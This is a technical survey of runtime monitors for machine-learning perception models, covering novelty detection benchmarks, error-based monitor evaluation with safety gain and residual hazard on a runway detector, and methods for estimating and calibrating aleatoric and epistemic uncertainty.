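Researchers usually report two figures. *AUROC* is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. *FPR95* is the share of foreign inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because these papers treat "familiar" as the positive answer. If an alarm warns of unfamiliar inputs, FPR95 is its miss rate when 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms.

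A common test uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. Unfamiliar images are called *far* if they are plainly different, such as close-ups of surface textures, and *near* if they show things that resemble the 1,000 classes but don't belong to them.

Many recent detectors use CLIP, a *vision-language model* that learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector h with the vector e_i of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. A popular score called NegLabel adds a second list of words, unrelated to any of the classes, with vectors n_j:

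S(x) = Σ_i exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) / [ Σ_i exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) + Σ_j exp(cos(h, n_j)/τ) ]

Here cos measures the similarity of two vectors and τ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the distance τ above. If the classes are "cat" and "dog" and the second list includes "goose", a photograph of a goose will match the second list better, so S will be low.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved the choice of these extra words. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) instead combined the original CLIP with a version adapted to ImageNet, so an image scores high only if it satisfies both.

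| Foreign images | Detector | AUROC | Foreign images that pass (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Xu and colleagues | 96.7% | 17.0% |
| Far | Tamang and colleagues | 95.7% | 18.5% |
| Near | Xu and colleagues | 82.2% | 65.4% |
| Near, average of three sets | Tamang and colleagues | 89.1% | 41.3% |
| Near, NINCO set only | Tamang and colleagues | 83.4% | 59.4% |

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), another variation on the extra-word method, reaches 95.0% and 21.6% on far images with a larger CLIP model. Detection of far images is thus fairly good, though about one foreign image in five or six still gets through. On near images, Xu and colleagues' detector misses about two in three. The near averages in the table come from different sets of images, and Tamang and colleagues' average is higher because it includes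 one set on which their detector scores 96%. On NINCO, their hardest set, it misses three in five.

Language has not obviously helped detect the near images. Xu and colleagues compared their new detector with ASH, a 2023 method that uses no text, and both had an AUROC of 82.2% on these images. Unlike ASH, the new detector does not need training on ImageNet.

A test's label can also be misleading. Tamang and colleagues include a "hard" category, in which small groups of ImageNet classes serve as familiar and foreign data for each other. Their detector averages 98.0% AUROC there, higher than on the far images. With only ten or twenty familiar classes, a foreign image has fewer classes to be confused with. The detector did worse when the familiar data had 100 classes.

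The best score also depends on the underlying model. For methods trained on ImageNet or other extra data, Xu and colleagues list far-out-of-distribution AUROCs of 81.6% for maximum softmax probability, 91.0% for nearest-neighbour distance and 91.5% for energy. For CLIP without such training, energy drops to 79.6% and Mahalanobis distance to 61.5%, while a softmax score reaches 90.8%. Energy probably drops partly because CLIP's similarities must lie between −1 and 1, so their overall level can vary little between inputs.

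All of these results use "foreign" in an unusual sense, to mean that an image's subject is missing from a list of 1,000 classes, even if the model has seen thousands of images like it. CLIP's 400 million training pairs, for example, came from the internet and surely include many geese. The tests also credit a detector for flagging a foreign image whether or not anything would have gone wrong, which bears on the objection in the title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

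*OODBench* (2026) measures how accurately vision-language models answer questions about unfamiliar images. The accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 87% on in-distribution images to 75% on one out-of-distribution set and 59% on another.

### One input or a whole stream

When Xu and colleagues' detector classifies a test image as unlike the training data with high confidence, it turns the image into an extra "word" and uses it to score later images. Without this step, its AUROC on a standard group of four datasets far from the training data falls from 97.4% to 94.6%, and its FPR95 rises from 14% to 24%. An image's score therefore depends partly on which images came before it, which a benchmark average does not show.

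Earlier inputs can also show whether conditions as a whole have changed. At dusk, each image from a landing aircraft may be no darker than the darkest few per cent of the training images, so a check on single images raises no warning. But a hundred such images in a row would be very unlikely under the training distribution. A single bizarre frame may be reason to distrust the answer for that frame without being evidence that conditions have changed.

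A standard rule for detecting such a change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Let u_t be the darkness of image t, scaled so that the training images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Starting from C_0 = 0, the monitor computes

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + u_t − k)

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero in normal conditions. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, suppose that seven images have darkness values of 1.2, 0.3, 1.5, 1.1, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.6. The sum goes 0.7, 0.5, 1.5, 2.1, 3.5, 3.8, 4.9, and the alarm sounds at the seventh image. A check that flags only the darkest 1% of single images needs a value above about 2.3, so it would have missed all seven.

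Waiting for evidence to build up delays the alarm, and designers have to trade that delay against false alarms. If the values are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 4 gives an alarm about 8 images after the average darkness rises by one standard deviation. In unchanged conditions, it gives a false alarm about every 340 images, or every 34 seconds at ten images per second. Raising the threshold to 10 increases the delay to about 20 images, or two seconds, and the average time between false alarms to nearly four hours.

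Video strongly violates the independence assumption. If a cloud darkens one frame, it will darken the next twenty as well, and the sum will count them as twenty separate pieces of evidence. Designers can sample frames further apart, which lengthens the delay, or set the threshold from recordings of normal operation instead of from the formula. Tests based on conformal prediction can limit false alarms without assuming a normal distribution, but in their basic form they too assume that the order of the inputs carries no information.

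## An unfamiliar input is not always a wrong answer

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, not by the novelty they detect. Their argument has four premises:

1. A runtime monitor exists to stop a model's wrong answers before the rest of the system acts on them.
2. Novelty and error come apart, because models are often right about unfamiliar inputs and sometimes wrong about familiar ones.
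3. "Unfamiliar" has no clear boundary, while "wrong" does.
4. Researchers can count errors directly, because their test images come with correct answers.

If all four hold, a novelty score is a vague stand-in for something that researchers could simply measure.

To illustrate the vague boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, Guérin and colleagues brightened the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% after the first step, 55% after the second and 38% after the third. Anyone testing a novelty detector on these images has to choose which step counts as unfamiliar, because the images themselves provide no clear cutoff.

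They also tested how closely novelty corresponds to error by simulating a perfect novelty detector. This is easy in an experiment because the experimenter knows where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and ran two networks on every pair, for a total of 54 tests. Some of the unfamiliar collections showed new kinds of object, some were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and some contained *adversarial attacks*, small deliberate changes that make a network fail.

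When the images showed new kinds of object, every alarm was correct, because the network had no right answer to give. But in at least half of those tests, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified familiar images. On the altered and attacked images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend on the mix of images. Suppose a network classifies 94% of 10,000 familiar images correctly and is also given 10,000 images of new kinds of object. It makes 600 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 errors out of 10,600, or 94%. If only 100 images show something new, the same detector catches 100 errors out of 700, or 14%. A vehicle on a regular route probably meets new kinds of object rarely, so a benchmark full of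 unfamiliar images would overstate the share of the vehicle's errors that a novelty detector could catch.

Engineers who choose a monitor by its novelty score may also pick one that is worse at catching errors. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the rankings for detecting novelty and for detecting errors differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags internal activations beyond their range in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the novelty tests. Training a monitor without the images that the network misclassifies can also help it catch errors, because those images are poor examples of normal operation. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at 68%.

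### Detectors that do not measure novelty either

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many popular detectors fail even as measures of novelty. A distance score measures whether an image produces unusual features, and a softmax score measures whether the network's output is split between its labels, but neither directly measures whether the image came from a different distribution. In one test, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart received photographs of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

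A better distance formula would not fully solve this. The researchers estimated the best that any score could do with a network's features by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images. A real detector has no foreign examples to learn from. Even with this advantage and the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set of foreign images.

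Whether an alarm is false can depend on whether the detector is meant to find novelty or error. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could be right, and detectors based on softmax scores tend to flag them. These are false alarms if the goal is to detect novelty, because the photographs come from the same collection as the training data. Some may still be useful for detecting errors, since the network could easily have picked the wrong object. A softmax score can therefore detect errors reasonably well even if it detects novelty poorly.

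Training a network to detect novelty better can also make it less accurate. In *outlier exposure*, engineers train the network to give low-confidence predictions on a set of foreign images. In the 2025 paper's tests, this reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A hospital with a new scanner would usually prefer a model that reads the new images correctly to one that flags them all.

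### Errors that nobody has labelled

Researchers can count errors directly only in conditions for which they have labelled data. Hodge and colleagues note that data on situations that lead to serious accidents, for example, can be expensive and dangerous to collect. Sinha and colleagues observe that the failures people blame on out-of-distribution (OOD) data generally come from conditions missing from both the training data and the simulated tests.

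In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared a monitor trained on a person detector's errors with several novelty monitors. They labelled photographs by whether the detector had missed anyone and trained the first monitor to predict the label. They then let each monitor reject photographs and measured what share of the people in the remaining photographs the detector had found. Without a monitor, the share was 64.3%. Three novelty monitors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, left it at about 65%, while the monitor trained on errors raised it to 84.5%.

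This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues, but only for familiar kinds of image. On six kinds the monitor had not trained on, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the error-trained monitor averaged 34.2% and a nearest-neighbour test averaged 32.8%. The nearest-neighbour test did better on sketches. What the monitor had learned about errors in ordinary photographs mostly did not carry over to these images.

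Guérin and colleagues could accept this result, because their argument is about how to score monitors, and they recommend including unfamiliar images in error-based tests. But such a test covers only the unfamiliar conditions someone thought to include.

Dario and colleagues point out another advantage of checking inputs. Most operational design domain (ODD) monitors apply explicit rules, which engineers can verify and which can run before the model does. For example, an engineer can prove that a program raises an alarm whenever the altitude reading is below 20 metres, but not that a monitor raises one whenever a runway detector is wrong, because nobody can write "the detector is wrong" as a rule about the image.

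### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting errors has a weakness of its own, since some errors matter far more than others. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to crash if it fails to detect a distant bird than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore define three measures by their effect on the whole system. Let S be a score for how safe the system is over the rest of its run, and M a score for its progress on its mission. Averaged over all inputs:

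safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without the monitor. The usual simplification sets S to 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor does not reject its answer, and to 1 otherwise. It sets M to 0 if the monitor rejects a correct answer, and to 1 otherwise. Each of the three measures is then a share of the test images.

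Suppose that a perfect novelty detector monitors a runway detector on 100 images.

| | Runway detector wrong | Runway detector right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 unfamiliar images (alarm) | 6 | 9 |
| 85 familiar images (silence) | 4 | 81 |

This monitor would get a perfect score on a novelty benchmark, yet it leaves a residual hazard of 0.04 and has an availability cost of 0.09. Its safety gain is 6/100, or 0.06, because the hazard without it would be 0.10, the runway detector's error rate.

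The simplification can make a monitor look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the camera had some fault. The monitor stopped the car whenever it detected an anomaly. When the researchers scored it frame by frame on detection errors, it had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, so it seemed to remove three-quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability. But when they scored it on accidents, it prevented only half of them, and its availability cost was 0.80. Any alarm ended the drive, so a single false alarm could keep the car from finishing its journey.

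False alarms can also reduce safety. In a test of emergency landing for drones, a monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored it on candidate landing sites, but only a third when they scored it on where the drone would land. If the monitor rejects a good site and there is no other, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

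Dario and colleagues used the simplified measures to compare three kinds of monitor on the same detector. Their dataset, LARD, contains synthetic images of landing approaches made with Google Earth Studio. They kept only the training images inside the approach cone, about 64% of them. Images of the same runway look very similar, so they used different runways for training the detector (6,410 images of 22 runways), validation (1,458 images of five) and testing (2,212 images of 79).

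The monitors ran in series. A domain check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone. It could not check for fog or darkness, because LARD has no weather or lighting data. The image-property check described earlier ran next. After the detector had run, an activation monitor checked for unusual values in the detector's last layer before the output. An image passed only if none of the three monitors flagged it.

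The alarm precision in this table, derived from the published figures, is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Domain check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
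| Domain + image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Domain + activations | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Image properties + activations | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 20% of the images, so random alarms would have a precision of 20%. The domain check is barely more precise, because the detector was wrong almost as often on test images inside the approach cone (20%) as on those outside it (22%). The team had trained it only on images from inside the cone, so it had generalised beyond its training data, as Guérin and colleagues warn can happen. The activation monitor, the only one that uses the detector's own computations, is clearly more precise.

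Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since random alarms would also overlap little. Together, the three monitors caught 215 errors, compared with about 182 expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The team damaged every test image in 15 ways (five kinds of damage, each at three strengths). The domain check played no part because it does not use the image. In this table, residual hazard is the detector's error rate minus the safety gain.

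| Damage | Detector error rate | Image properties: safety gain | Image properties: availability cost | Activations: safety gain | Activations: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Brightness, medium | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.537 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| Brightness, large | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur, small | 0.246 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
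| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Defocus blur, large | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.587 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Fog, large | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted-glass blur, small | 0.272 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
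| Frosted-glass blur, large | 0.407 | 0.284 | 0.433 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.037 | 0.146 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The image-property monitor has an excellent safety gain, but in five rows it rejected every image, as its gain and cost adding up to 1 shows. An alarm that was always on would have scored the same in those rows. In the thickest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of the images although the detector was right about 71% of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. Fog is also outside the ODD, so those alarms are at least correct as domain warnings.

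The activation monitor had the opposite problem. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that damage to the images disrupts this kind of monitor because the monitor depends on the model. It examines the values behind each box the detector draws, so it may have nothing to examine if noise leaves the detector with no boxes. This is a good reason to keep a check on the input even when the goal is to catch errors.

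### Using the results in a safety case

A safety case needs evidence about harm, which these measurements don't provide. With all three monitors running, about one undamaged image in ten still produced an error without an alarm. Whether that endangers an aircraft depends on how long errors persist, how far they shift the estimated position, and whether other instruments reveal the mistake. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because failing even 1% of the time can cause serious hazards. They also find that most OOD research examines the effect on the learned component but does not trace it through the whole system.

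The measurements also depend on how often each condition occurs. If w_c is the share of images taken in condition c, and RH_c is the residual hazard in that condition, the overall residual hazard is

RH = Σ_c w_c · RH_c

With the image-property and activation monitors running, residual hazard was 0.131 on undamaged images and 0.275 on images with medium frosted-glass blur. If 5% of images in service had that blur and the rest were undamaged, the overall residual hazard would be 0.138. If 30% had it, the overall residual hazard would be 0.174. The experiment measured RH_c for the conditions it covered, but the share of images in each condition has to come from records of real operation.

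Within these limits, monitors can support narrower claims. A verified domain check is evidence that the system will detect when it leaves the conditions assumed in its safety case, provided that the sensors work. Hodge and colleagues recommend giving developers numerical targets, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". If tests reveal a region where the component performs badly, engineers can collect more data there or remove that region from the ODD. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a learned monitor on safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, and presents a safety case for a scenario with a stopped car ahead.

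Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply to one monitor with one model in one domain. Retraining the runway detector would change its model scope, so the team would have to measure the monitors again, even if the monitors themselves had not changed.

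## Estimating how uncertain a model is

The runway detector attaches a confidence number to every box it draws. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell pointed out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) that neural networks tend to be overconfident. The number may therefore stay high when the box is wrong, so a pilot can't rely on it alone to catch errors. A single number also mixes two reasons for doubt that call for different responses.

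### Two reasons for doubt

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. If a runway and a parallel taxiway look identical at dusk, the detector can't tell them apart however many dusk images it trains on. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more or better training data can reduce. A sharp image of a runway should produce epistemic uncertainty if the training data included no runways with that type of surface.

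A novelty alarm should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, because inputs can be ambiguous even in familiar conditions. For example, a detector trained on thousands of dusk images should still report high aleatoric uncertainty at dusk, so an alarm that responded to aleatoric uncertainty would give false warnings every evening.

The remedies differ too, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If an unfamiliar object is clearly visible, a person may recognise it, so the system should ask one. If something is blocking the view, the system should take another picture. They add that people often have information the model lacks. A pilot who knows the airport may identify the runway at dusk even when the image alone is ambiguous.

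An alarm meant to catch errors should respond to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since either can lead to a wrong answer. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) use epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar images and total uncertainty, which combines both kinds, to find misclassified ones.

### Splitting one bit of uncertainty

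Most methods get several predictions for the same input and compare them. Suppose that M networks each assign probabilities to the possible labels, with p_m(y) for network m and label y, and that p̄ is their average. *Entropy* measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

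The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which counts as aleatoric. The remainder, I, measures how much the networks disagree and counts as epistemic.

| Network 1: probability of A | Network 2: probability of A | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
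| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The first two ensembles both average 50/50, so a display that showed only the average would make them look identical. In the first, both networks give A and B equal probability. In the second, one network is certain of A and the other is certain of B, so at least one of them is wrong.

When the output is a quantity rather than a label, variance measures uncertainty in place of entropy. If two networks estimate the distance to a runway as 1,000 and 1,060 metres, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the aleatoric variance is 100 and the epistemic variance is 900. Disagreement between the networks therefore accounts for 90% of the total variance, and the combined standard deviation is about 32 metres.

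With two labels, the total uncertainty in the entropy split can't exceed one bit, so if both networks output 50/50, none of it can be epistemic. De Jong and colleagues describe this as a major limitation of the formula. Both networks might output 50/50 on a completely foreign image because nothing in it resembles either label, and the formula would then class the resulting uncertainty as ambiguity in the data.

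Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble has high epistemic uncertainty when its members confidently contradict each other. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, each certain of a different label. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible, because only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on where the data lie. For a monitor, disagreement and distance seem the more useful definitions, since a pilot gains little from hearing that only two contradictory models remain.

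### Ensembles, dropout and evidential networks

A *deep ensemble* is the most direct way to produce these predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five networks by default, each on all of the data but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and then average the networks' probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data gave worse results, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. During operation, the system has to store all five networks and run them on every input, although it can run them in parallel.

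*Monte Carlo dropout*, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, needs only one stored network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on during operation, run the same input through the network many times and compare the results. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models that fit the data, weighted by their plausibility. De Jong and colleagues use 50 runs per input, which would mean 500 runs a second for a camera that takes ten images a second. They also find that the dropout rate engineers choose can strongly affect the epistemic estimate.

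*Evidential deep learning* needs one network and one run. The network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities instead of a single set. With two labels, A and B, this distribution is defined by two positive numbers, α_A and α_B. The predicted probability of A is α_A / (α_A + α_B), and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. The outputs (2, 2) and (200, 200) both predict 50/50, but the first gives a wider distribution, which is read as higher epistemic uncertainty.

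Shen and colleagues worked out what the usual training methods lead such a network to output. If η(x) is the vector of true label probabilities for input x, the ideal output is

α(x) = α₀ + η(x)/λ

where α₀ is usually a vector of ones and λ is a setting that engineers choose. With λ = 0.01, an image whose label is A 90% of the time should get the output (91, 11), whether the network trained on a thousand images or a million. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as data accumulate, and this number doesn't. In their experiments it stayed almost constant while accuracy rose. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are really out-of-distribution detectors, close relatives of the energy score. Even in that role they can fail, because training on familiar data alone may leave the outputs for foreign inputs free to take arbitrary values.

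Ensembles and dropout can also stay confident far from the data, because all the models they average can become more certain as an input moves away from the decision boundary. Suppose two classifiers separate A from B by a single feature x, and the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 2x in one and 3x in the other. Both have their boundary at x = 0. At x = 1, they give A probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95. At x = 10, both probabilities exceed 0.99999, so total uncertainty and disagreement almost vanish, even if no training example had x above 2. Many common networks behave roughly like this far from their data.

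In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained 17 methods on data about white wines and tested whether the methods gave higher epistemic uncertainty for red wines than for new white ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched for distance from the training data, so the reds differed mainly in how their features combined. The cost columns below give typical settings, which may differ from those used in this test.

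| Method | Networks stored | Runs per input | AUROC, all red wines | AUROC, matched for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 97% | 67% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 50 | 94% | 53% |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 48% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 98% | 54% |
| Classifier trained on both colours | – | – | 99.7% | 95% |

On the first test, the ensemble and dropout did well, but so did plain distance, which takes far less computation. The evidential network did no better than guessing. On the second test, even the ensemble was weak, although the last row shows that the two colours were still easy to tell apart. Extra computation only slightly improved sensitivity to unusual combinations of features.

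Networks can also agree because they make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on points from a curve that oscillates steeply with almost no noise on the left and flattens out with a lot of noise on the right. All the networks smoothed over the steep part in the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low where its predictions were wrong. Its estimate of the noise there was too high because it included those errors.

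Hodge and colleagues, who describe a traffic-sign reader, point out that a model can fail to learn a particular sign because of its training settings rather than a lack of images. Five networks trained with the same settings might all misread that sign in the same way, so an alarm that relies on disagreement between them would not go off.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that an ensemble misses part of the variation it should measure. Its networks have different random starts but the same training data, so it doesn't measure how the answer would change with a different sample. To measure both effects, the researchers trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts for each. The predictions varied more than the ordinary ensemble had estimated. The researchers therefore recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. A high estimate is a reason for concern,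 but the true uncertainty may be high even when the estimate is low.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful to an operator only if the two estimates respond to different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found little sign of this when they applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

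Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous kinds of image are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. They had more success with two unrelated scores, Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty, which had a correlation of only 0.15. Mahalanobis distance also had almost no correlation with how much human labellers disagreed about an image.

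De Jong and colleagues object that correlation between the two estimates is the wrong test, because good estimates must rise together when the true uncertainties do. They instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time, either by training on less data, which should raise only epistemic uncertainty, or by shuffling some of the labels, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved as intended, rising when data were scarce and having a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of shuffled labels. The aleatoric estimate responded to both changes, even though it should have responded only to the shuffled labels.

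That is encouraging for novelty alarms, which need only the epistemic estimate. But when de Jong and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to a new task, each estimate correlated above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was supposed to ignore. Mucsányi and colleagues had started from pretrained networks, which may explain part of the conflict. Engineers often do the same to save time and data. De Jong and colleagues also measured averages over whole datasets, whereas a pilot needs the right reading for the current image.

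Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs from 13 real datasets but generated the answers from known random functions with known noise, so they could compare estimated uncertainties with the true ones. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of functions that fit the data, the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the estimates was 0.36 for a deep ensemble and 0.57 for an evidential network. The entanglement therefore looked milder than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. It looked worse when Wizgall and colleagues also counted the model's systematic error as epistemic, and that error should surely count for a monitor. The tests covered only numerical predictions from tabular data, not images.

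*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, leaving a total that is little more than the aleatoric part. Engineers who replace a small network with a larger one might then see fewer novelty alarms and wrongly conclude that operating conditions had become more familiar.

One response is to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) takes the epistemic estimate from disagreement within an ensemble and has the model learn the aleatoric estimate separately. As intended, the aleatoric estimate was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. But it matched human disagreement only where the training data included labels for that disagreement, which few datasets have.

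*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two concepts. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest starting from the task, such as deciding when to withhold an answer, and then choosing the scores that do it well. This seems right for a runtime monitor. The entropy formula provides a candidate score, but engineers still have to measure what it detects.

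### Calibration and its loss under shift

Even a total uncertainty score needs to mean what it appears to mean. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. As Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) define it in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, among all the cases to which the model assigns a probability of b, the label in question must be the true one a share b of the time. A common measure of the mismatch sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

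ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g of the N predictions fall in group g. ECE stands for *expected calibration error*.

A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate, and its confidence scores may not help identify its errors. The runway detector is right on about 80% of ordinary test images. If it gave every box a confidence of 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated on those images, but a pilot couldn't use the score to tell a good box from a bad one.

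Calibration is an average over all conditions. Suppose that 90% of images are clear and the detector is right on 84% of them, while the other 10% have low sun and it is right on only 44%. If the detector always reports 80% confidence, it is calibrated overall, but its confidence is far too high whenever the sun is low. Researchers can require calibration within many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues find that this takes an impractical amount of data in common settings.

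The softmax function does not ensure that a classifier's outputs match real frequencies. A common fix, *temperature scaling*, divides all the logits by a constant T chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidence but never the top label. With T = 2, logits of 10 and 8 become 5 and 4, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

The correction works only while conditions resemble the held-out data. The runway detector was right on 58% of images with medium defocus blur. A confidence of 80%, which was correct on ordinary images, would be 22 percentage points too high on these, and a constant fitted to images without blur can't correct for the difference.

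In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles, on test images corrupted with increasing severity. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary images was a poor predictor of calibration on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on ordinary images but did worse than other methods on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles were the most robust overall, and about five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

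Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere. Wizgall and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which single-network methods detected foreign inputs well but were poorly calibrated under shift, and a 2023 study in which models that predict quantities became strongly overconfident under real-world shifts. In their own 2026 wine test, the two methods whose estimates best matched the true uncertainty in their benchmark barely reacted to the distance-matched red wines. This suggests why no method works for every shift, since one that estimates uncertainty well on familiar data can still miss a particular kind of shift.

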